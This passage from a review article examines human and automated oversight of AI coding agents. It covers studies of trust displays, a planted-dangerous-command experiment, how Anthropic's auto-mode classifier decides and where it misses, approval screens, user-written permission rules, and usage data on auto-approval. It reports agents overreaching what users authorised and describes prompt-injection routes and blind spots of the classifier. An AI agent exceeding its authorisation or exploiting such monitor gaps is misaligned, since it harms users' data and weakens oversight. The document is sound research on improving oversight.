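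Thirty-seven people used both the console and a chat interface. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so the agent took the same steps and made the same errors with either interface. Average trust, measured by two questions, was 5.54 out of 7 with the console and 4.36 with the chat interface. Twenty-one people trusted the system more with the console, and seven trusted it less.

The study provides much weaker evidence about understanding, and does not establish that the console improved it. During some tasks, the researchers asked people which changes had taken effect and which goals still applied. People answered 84.8% of these questions correctly with the console and 73.3% with chat, but only eight people answered questions with both interfaces. Of those eight, three did better with the console, two did better with chat and three did equally well with both.

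The figures for overconfidence have the same limitation. People rated their confidence before answering each set of questions, and the researchers compared it with the share of sets that people answered entirely correctly:

| | Chat | Console |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Sets answered entirely correctly | 9 of 20 (45.0%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Overconfidence | 25.8 points | 13.2 points |

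People were about equally confident with both interfaces, but more of their answers were correct with the console, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. That is a good way to reduce overconfidence, but the result depends on a difference of three sets of answers. Yang and colleagues describe it as a narrower gap in their sample and do not claim that the console calibrated people's confidence.

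At one point in each task, participants had to correct the agent. They succeeded in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface, but nobody succeeded with both. Eighteen people succeeded only with the console and 18 only with chat. If success had depended mainly on skill, many of them should have succeeded twice. The tasks people received, or the order in which they did them, may have decided the outcome, so the equal scores are weak evidence about the effect of either interface.

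The increase in trust is a clearer result, but it may not have been warranted. Both interfaces showed the same runs, so the agent was equally dependable in each. A display can therefore raise trust by more than one point on a seven-point scale without any change in the agent. Some of the added trust may have been reasonable, because the console offered ways to undo mistakes, and people can sensibly delegate more when errors are easier to reverse. Eleven people used its rollback function, compared with two in the chat interface. The researchers did not vary how well the agent performed, which Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust requires.

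In a separate automated test, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, while an ordinary agent using the same model but without the console's checks did so in 18. The difference could be due to chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long.

### Involving people while the agent works

Some designers try to involve people throughout a task instead of presenting the finished result all at once. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that will affect later steps. The user sees the formula, the cells it uses and an explanation, and can ask a question, edit the step or try an alternative. Unlike an approval screen that shows a log, PISTA allows the user to inspect and change the work each step has produced.

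Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version of the same agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the required parts with PISTA and 50% without it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but Sabouri and colleagues do not report a significance test for that difference. These counts include problems that the software pointed out. Because nobody planted errors, there is no way to know how many problems each person could have found, and the agent may have made more mistakes in some sessions than in others.

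PISTA helped people explain what the agent had done. Their explanations contained an average of 4.38 relevant points, such as a formula or the reason for a change, compared with 2.94 without it. They also wrote shorter instructions, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again.

In interviews, several participants said they trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step. One said they trusted it more even though they still checked its work by hand. Another said that because they trusted it more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work produces calibrated trust, but they did not test whether people trusted correct steps more than wrong ones. If seeing each step makes people check less, the benefit may shrink as they get used to the tool, which a one-hour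 session could not show.

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) found that a more informative display does not always raise trust. Vibe-GUIDE draws a map of a software project's main functions and the connections between them, and highlights the parts that a coding agent is changing. The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use the map alongside a chat window and eight to use the chat window alone. Everyone completed three tasks, each building on the last.

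Developers scored almost the same on the main test of how well they understood the finished project, with median scores of 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Those with the map tended to know more about how parts of the project were connected, while those without it tended to know more about where particular code was, but both differences could be due to chance. Median trust in the agent was slightly lower with the map, at 17 out of 20 compared with 18.

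The clearest difference was in speed. Developers without the map typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with the map took 0.4 minutes longer. The map may have helped developers remember the project as it grew. Chou and colleagues looked at many outcomes and had not planned this comparison, so they recommend testing it again.

All 48 attempts passed the tests that came with the tasks, so the experiment could not show whether the map helped people catch errors. The researchers' records show that the map marked affected parts of the project after 19 of the agent's changes. After nine of those changes, developers looked at one or more of the marked parts before giving the agent its next instruction. All eight developers with the map said they had accepted some changes without really checking them. The tests were already passing, which gave them little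 reason to look further.

### Which effects the experiments measured

The table compares each new display with the alternative in the same experiment. The result for the alternative comes first, and a dash means the researchers did not measure or report the outcome.

| Study and new display | Trust or confidence | Speed | Comprehension | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: trace with linked requirements and assumptions | Confidence in wrongly accepted answers: 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7 | 233 to 221 seconds per answer; unclear | — | 13 of 24 wrong answers with both |
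| Yan and colleagues: diagram of a coding run | — | 99.7 to 44.0 seconds per question | 76% to 95% correct | — |
| Yang and colleagues: task-state console | Trust: 4.36 to 5.54 out of 7 | 65.7 to 85.3 seconds to intervene (median); unclear | 73.3% to 84.8% correct; unclear | — |
| Sabouri and colleagues: spreadsheet agent that pauses at each step | Higher trust in interviews; no rating | — | 2.94 to 4.38 points per explanation | 1.75 to 2.12 problems per session; not tested |
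| Chou and colleagues: map of a software project | Trust: 18 to 17 out of 20 | Extra time on later tasks: 4.5 to 0.4 minutes | 5.5 to 6.0 out of 16; unclear | — |
| Zhao and colleagues: dashboard for several agents | — | 145 to 90 seconds per question | 80% to 93% correct | — |

The studies did not measure error detection for four of the six displays: the coding diagram, the task-state console, the project map and the dashboard. They also did not measure trust or confidence for the diagram and the dashboard, speed for the spreadsheet agent, or comprehension for the linked checklist. No study measured all four outcomes, so it is unknown whether the displays that most improved comprehension would also have helped people reject bad work.

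Researchers could fill the most important gap with existing methods. They could plant silent defects in some of the runs that people view in VibeTrace or AgentGUI, ask people to accept or reject each result, and record their confidence. A study would need about 140 judgements of wrong work with each display, nearly six times as many as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues collected, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 70% in the share of errors caught. Thirty-five people could provide these by judging four wrong results with each display, although the study would need somewhat more people if some were consistently better reviewers than others.

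*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends testing whether people's trust is better calibrated when they see reliability estimates based on measurements of the agent than when they see the agent's own stated confidence. It also recommends following users over time to see whether their trust approaches the agent's real reliability. None of the six experiments showed people how often the agent had succeeded at similar work.

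## Experiments on permission prompts, plans and rules

A person who reviews a finished run can take time over it and send the work back, but a person answering a permission prompt has to decide in the middle of the run, usually seeing only the next command. Researchers can test these decisions much as they test code review, by planting dangerous requests and counting how many people refuse them.

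### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest such experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Auto mode relies on a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded whether the tester did.

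The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

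Requiring approval from both the human and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The human check would have stopped one more command for about every 175 testers, each of whom also had to answer the routine prompts in their session.

People also refused only 5.2% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If people and the classifier had made mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Some commands were apparently hard for both of them to recognise as dangerous, so adding a person protects less than one would expect from the separate detection rates of people and the classifier.

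Testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. The fall fits earlier findings on habituation to warnings, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

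Using a test environment instead of their own projects probably made the testers less careful than developers are at work, because they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. But knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic calls them testers in its text and developers in its chart, so it is unclear how well they could read a shell command.

Anthropic also sells the alternative that did better. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

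The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier stopped, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands they refused. Still, the gap between them is too wide for that omission to reverse the result. Even if the testers approved every safe command, the percentage of dangerous commands they stopped and the percentage of safe commands they approved would add up to 113.6%, compared with 100% for guessing. The classifier would have to block three-quarters of safe commands to tell safe commands from dangerous ones that poorly.

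Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These sessions had real consequences, but people who choose auto mode may do different work, so the comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the difference.

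### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files without a check, and can do anything covered by a narrow permission from the user, such as running a code formatter. It can also edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits later. The classifier handles everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

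The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a bad command, or the results of tool calls, where an attacker could hide instructions. More than 20 rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or skipping a safety check. The classifier's decision also depends on what the user authorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

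The decision has up to two stages. The first gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
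|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 safe actions, the first stage would block 850, and the second would release all but 40 of those. Out of 100 dangerous actions, the first stage would block about 93, and the second would release about ten of those. The second stage therefore spares users many interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through.

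With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The figures describe an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, those changes reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

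In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change. The agent might then force-push, which overwrites the history of the code, and the user may not have wanted that. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

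When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends. People therefore take over after the classifier has repeatedly flagged the agent's actions as dangerous. The 1,053 testers had no such warning, so their results do not measure how well people handle this situation.

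Anthropic intends the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A project cannot turn on auto mode through its own settings files, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What the text of a command leaves out

The classifier does much worse when the user's permission is unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear target, scope or level of risk. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Some of these actions never reached the classifier, because the agent achieved the same effect by editing a file inside the project.

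Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier blocked only 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the others, so it did no better than guessing. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and do not think their results contradict Anthropic's. But a high score on clearly dangerous commands does not predict how the classifier will handle a vague request.

Other commands are hard to judge because their effects depend on code that the prompt does not show. `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but with a faulty or malicious build file it could delete the source code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt was for `python3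 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured this problem with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran harmless code. They tested Claude Code's auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe ones.

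Another, stricter AI approver, which read the whole conversation, reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues then gave this approver a report of what each command did. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command in isolation and lists the changes. If the approver objects, Caper restores the saved copy. With these reports, harm fell to 7.8%, and the approver blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. When the approver had to predict the effects from the files instead, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

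Caper cannot take back an email or a network request, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network during their tests. A program could also behave well during the trial run and cause harm later, and the tests did not include an attacker who tried this. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but a person who sees only the command has the same problem as the classifier, because nobody can distinguish two identical prompts, however carefully they read them.

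### Showing people the consequence of an action

A permission prompt can also leave out earlier steps in the run. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the tool, so they can spot the problem only by seeing the earlier steps.

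Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens for such cases. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around what approval would do. In the invoice example, it showed that the file came from the full invoice records and that approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers still had to decide whether sending it would break the user's instructions.

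| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Sum of the two rates | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 137% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 147% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 155% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 162% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Those with the log refused unsafe requests 22.5 percentage points more often than those with the short description, and approved legitimate requests only about four points less often. The log therefore helped reviewers tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and also made them slightly more cautious.

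Comparing the last two screens isolates the effect of organisation, but the result is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, reviewers with the consequence screen had an approval rate for unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Their approval rate for legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. They also took about five seconds less per decision, though the interval for this difference only just excludes zero.

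The consequence screen did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests whichever screen they saw. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much.

At these median speeds, reviewing 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes with the consequence screen and 27 minutes with the short description. Reviewers also rated the work as considerably more demanding with the consequence screen. It therefore suits a few important decisions better than many routine ones.

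Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The requests, the people and the task all differed between the two studies. Hossain and colleagues' participants only had to review requests, and on average half of the requests were unsafe. In the earlier flight-simulation research, people also detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. The volunteers' results may therefore overstate how well developers would do when they see one dangerous prompt among hundreds while working on something else.

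The consequence screen also needs software that can determine an action's consequences. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When the monitor was allowed to block actions without asking anyone, runs with unsafe effects fell from 52 to six of 120 with one agent and from 58 to seven with another, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that spanned several steps when its records were complete, and 51 when some were missing.

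### Rules that people write in advance

People can set rules before the agent starts instead of answering prompts one by one. Ting Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Yan preregistered the study, recording the planned analysis before collecting the main data.

Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreaches, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

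The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
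| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the required actions.

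The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why these participants approved so often when asked. Participants who had chosen "never" for an action were not prompted about it, so those who were prompted may already have been more permissive. That cannot explain the weaker protection overall, because the 40% includes actions blocked by "never" rules. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already taken care of safety, but Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups rated their sense of control highly.

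In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved 46% of them. It also referred three of the 11 required actions. Blocking every referred action would have stopped all the overreach, but also more than a quarter of the required work. Asking people allowed more of the required work to go ahead, but also let through nearly half of the overreach.

Approving an overreaching action was not always a mistake, because overreach was defined by the assigned task and a user may want more than that. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the suggestion. However, some approvals went against preferences that participants had stated beforehand. In 56 cases, a participant who had said the assistant should never take a particular action later received a prompt about it under an "ask" rule,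 and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

No real money or private data was at risk, and the simulated day lasted only a few minutes. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Three of the four categories were broad enough to cover both useful and unwanted actions, which gave people a good reason to choose "ask". No task required the fourth, reading private data, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of that overreach without interfering with any task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Yan did not establish why, but notes that participants were setting a general rule without knowing which actions it would cover.

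### Approving a plan and joining in

A plan lets the user influence many actions with one decision. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, but that does not show that they reject the right plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al.) tested whether people do so, using six everyday tasks. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than the models in current agents. Its success rates are therefore mainly of historical interest, though how people react to a plausible plan may have changed less.

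The researchers varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it. Separately, they varied whether participants could correct each action as the agent carried out the plan or received only the result. Participants said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if it matched the quality of the plan or outcome.

In all four groups, whether or not people took part, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time and the correctness of the outcome about 65% of the time. Among people who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the good ones, but only about 13% distrusted the flawed ones. They therefore trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones, as they would if they ignored quality.

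This measure is somewhat harsh, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent completed one task correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs even though experts had found fault with its plan. A currency task is a clearer test. Its plan combined two trades in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, and every run with the unedited plan failed. Only 11% to 20% of the people who saw that plan distrusted it.

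Editing the plan helped only slightly with this task, raising the success rate to about one run in eight. In an alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct, people's edits introduced mistakes. The success rate fell from 95% to 75% among those who received only the result, and from 89% to 82% among those who could also correct the agent's actions.

Correcting actions helped most in a task about planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the user's request. The result was correct in 22% to 23% of runs when people could correct the agent, compared with 3% to 6% when they could not. People could see the chosen itinerary and compare it with the request in front of them, whereas in the currency task they had to understand how the agent turned steps into actions.

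Approving a good plan also did not ensure a correct result. Of the 717 runs whose plans received the highest quality rating, 235 ended with the wrong result. Current agents would fail much less often on such tasks, but users still cannot tell from a plan whether the agent will carry it out correctly.

### Which decisions to give to people

People judge best when the decision depends on information that they have and the software lacks, and when the prompt shows them what they need to decide. The trip task and the invoice screens both let people compare a specific outcome with a stated request. The classifier struggles with this comparison, because it often recognises a danger but misjudges whether the user agreed to it. Before overwriting shared code, an agent should therefore ask whether the user meant that by "clean up", in a prompt that names the code that would be lost and quotes the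 original request.

Routine commands are better left to automatic checks, because there are too many for people to read carefully and the text often does not reveal the effect. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that, whenever possible, these checks should run a command in an isolated copy of the project and examine what it does. A company should also measure how much safe work the checks block. Showing people fewer prompts will not by itself make them good at answering the rest. The second group in Yan's study saw only ten and still approved nearly half of the overreach.

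Hard limits suit actions that the user would never want, or whose damage nobody could undo. A rule against sending passwords outside the company does not depend on anyone paying attention. Some dangers are also hard to recognise from a permission prompt. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent that, before running the tests, it should download some files with a tool that secretly steals data. Each step looks like ordinary development work, so Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. An agent without access to customer records cannot leak them, even if both the classifier and the user approve the command.

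Agents often need some of that access to work on production systems, which customers depend on. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to these systems. The experiments support that advice only if the review is a separate task, with time to read and evidence of what the change will do. Another prompt during a coding session would probably help very little.

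## What usage data show about reliance on deployed agents

Experiments show how well people check an agent under conditions that researchers choose, while usage data show what people do in their own projects, where mistakes have real consequences. But the companies that collect these data rarely know which of an agent's actions were wrong, so most of their figures measure reliance without showing whether it was appropriate.

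### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

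The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked questions more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to request approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not ask at the right moments. Someone who lets an agent run until it asks a question is relying on it to recognise its own uncertainty, and an agent that has confidently misread a requirement has no reason to ask.

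Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. About half of these agents' activity was software engineering. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes labeled them as involving people when they did not.

### Skilled monitoring or complacency

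Anthropic thinks experienced users have shifted from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This change could be sensible, since people who approve commands one by one catch few dangerous ones.

The same figures also fit growing complacency. In the flight-simulation experiments, people checked less when the automation performed consistently, and Claude Code users may do the same after hundreds of good sessions. They may interrupt more because they have turned off permission prompts and can no longer redirect the agent by refusing one, so interruptions could increase while the total number of corrections falls. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input.

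People's reasons for interrupting agents do not settle whether they are complacent. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. The interruption figures also cover all interactive sessions, so they do not show whether the people who auto-approve also interrupt. In a survey of 202 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who gave agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review, which is more consistent with complacency.

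Researchers would need to know which turns were going wrong to separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 100 of 1,000 turns and users interrupt 90. If 70 of those interruptions are in bad turns, users are catching 70 of the 100 problems. If users interrupt at random, they will catch about 9 of the 100, but the interruption rate is 9% in both cases.

Reviewers could identify bad turns by reading a sample of runs without knowing which ones users had interrupted, and by tracing bugs reported later. They could then compare the same users' early and late sessions on similar work. If users have replaced approval with monitoring, they should stop the same share of bad turns or a larger one as they approve fewer actions individually. If they have become complacent, they should stop a smaller share, and more defects should surface later.

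Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides partial outcome data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. For each session, a model rated the user's expertise at the task and judged whether the work had succeeded. It counted a success as verified only if there was evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate or greater expertise did so in 28% to 33%. Experts also delegated more, with each message setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

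More delegation can therefore accompany better results, which gives some support to the skilled monitoring explanation. But expertise at a task is different from long use of a product. The model also rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent, then judged success from the same transcript. Passing tests and committed code would not reveal a silent defect.

Researchers can also apply Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust by checking whether people's reliance changes when the agent does. A new model release approximates this test. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. It also suggests that the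 most ambitious users did not quickly adjust their reliance to changes in capability. They may have needed several weeks with each model to learn what it could do, so the smooth increase does not prove that their trust was unwarranted.

### Who stays and what the software does by default

Auto-approval can be more common among experienced users even if nobody changes their behaviour, because some users stop using the agent before they become experienced. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always auto-approve while the rest never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 50 users auto-approve, so the share rises from 20% to 40%.

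Anthropic does not report how much of the increase in its approval figures came from users leaving. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

Data from Microsoft show that continued use depends on many things besides trust. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who tried GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal. They counted engineers as retained if the engineers used the tool on at least five of their first 14 days. Retention was more likely among engineers who had already been producing many code changes or whose colleagues used the tool. Company policy also matters. Soon after the study period, Microsoft announced that most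 of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI.

Default settings also affect the figures. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings, so the count of manual sessions included newcomers who did not know they had a choice. Auto mode has since become the default on several plans, and Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. If Anthropic repeated the analysis today, many new users would be letting the agent act without asking them, even in their first session, whether or not they trusted it.

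### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It argues that the high approval rate suggests many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people rely on agents too much, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The table shows four ways people could respond to 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous.

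| Reviewer | Prompts approved | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous commands | 99.9% | 10 of 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| Refuses 300 commands at random | 97% | 0.3 of 10 on average |
| Refuses the 10 dangerous commands and 290 others | 97% | 10 of 10 |

If 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, a 97% approval rate is compatible with catching all of them or almost none. At least 290 of the 300 refusals would be of safe commands, which people may refuse because they prefer another approach, so refusals are not good evidence of attention to safety either. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, because the testers approved most of them.

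*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without permission. In the paper's illustration of use inside OpenAI, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 (99%) and refused seven. In tests with artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which Codex went dangerously beyond the user's request.

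Comparisons over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in an earlier post, so refusals had since fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests. The gap between plans and prompts is also ambiguous, because a plan contains many choices, and a developer who dislikes one of them may send the whole plan back.

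The 97% figure also excludes commands that no longer produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as permissive as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

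Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex users at OpenAI also write rules that approve commands automatically. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and one user had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safety checks turned off. People who write such rules may have stopped reviewing commands, but they barely affect the approval rate because they see so few prompts.

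### Harm in flagged sessions

Outcomes are more informative than approval rates, and Anthropic made one of the few attempts to measure them by comparing flagged sessions. Among these, serious harm that the user had not requested was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database.

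The two percentages count harm that scored 7 or higher, but Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so the rates may have differed. For example, a blocked command might cause a flag, which would add harmless sessions to the auto mode total.

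Anthropic does not say whether people checked the model's scores or whether the model's input showed which mode a session had used. If the input showed that a classifier was blocking commands, that might have affected the scores.

The manual group also does not necessarily show what happens when people read each command. Many Claude Code users have broad rules that let commands run without a prompt in manual mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison is still useful to a company choosing between the two modes as people actually use them, but it is weaker evidence about careful review. Anthropic has acknowledged that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who examines every action.

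### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for a wider range of problems. The sessions came from 1,639 public code projects. Some developers had used agents inside a code editor and others from the command line. The researchers counted a departure from what the developer wanted only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the conversation.

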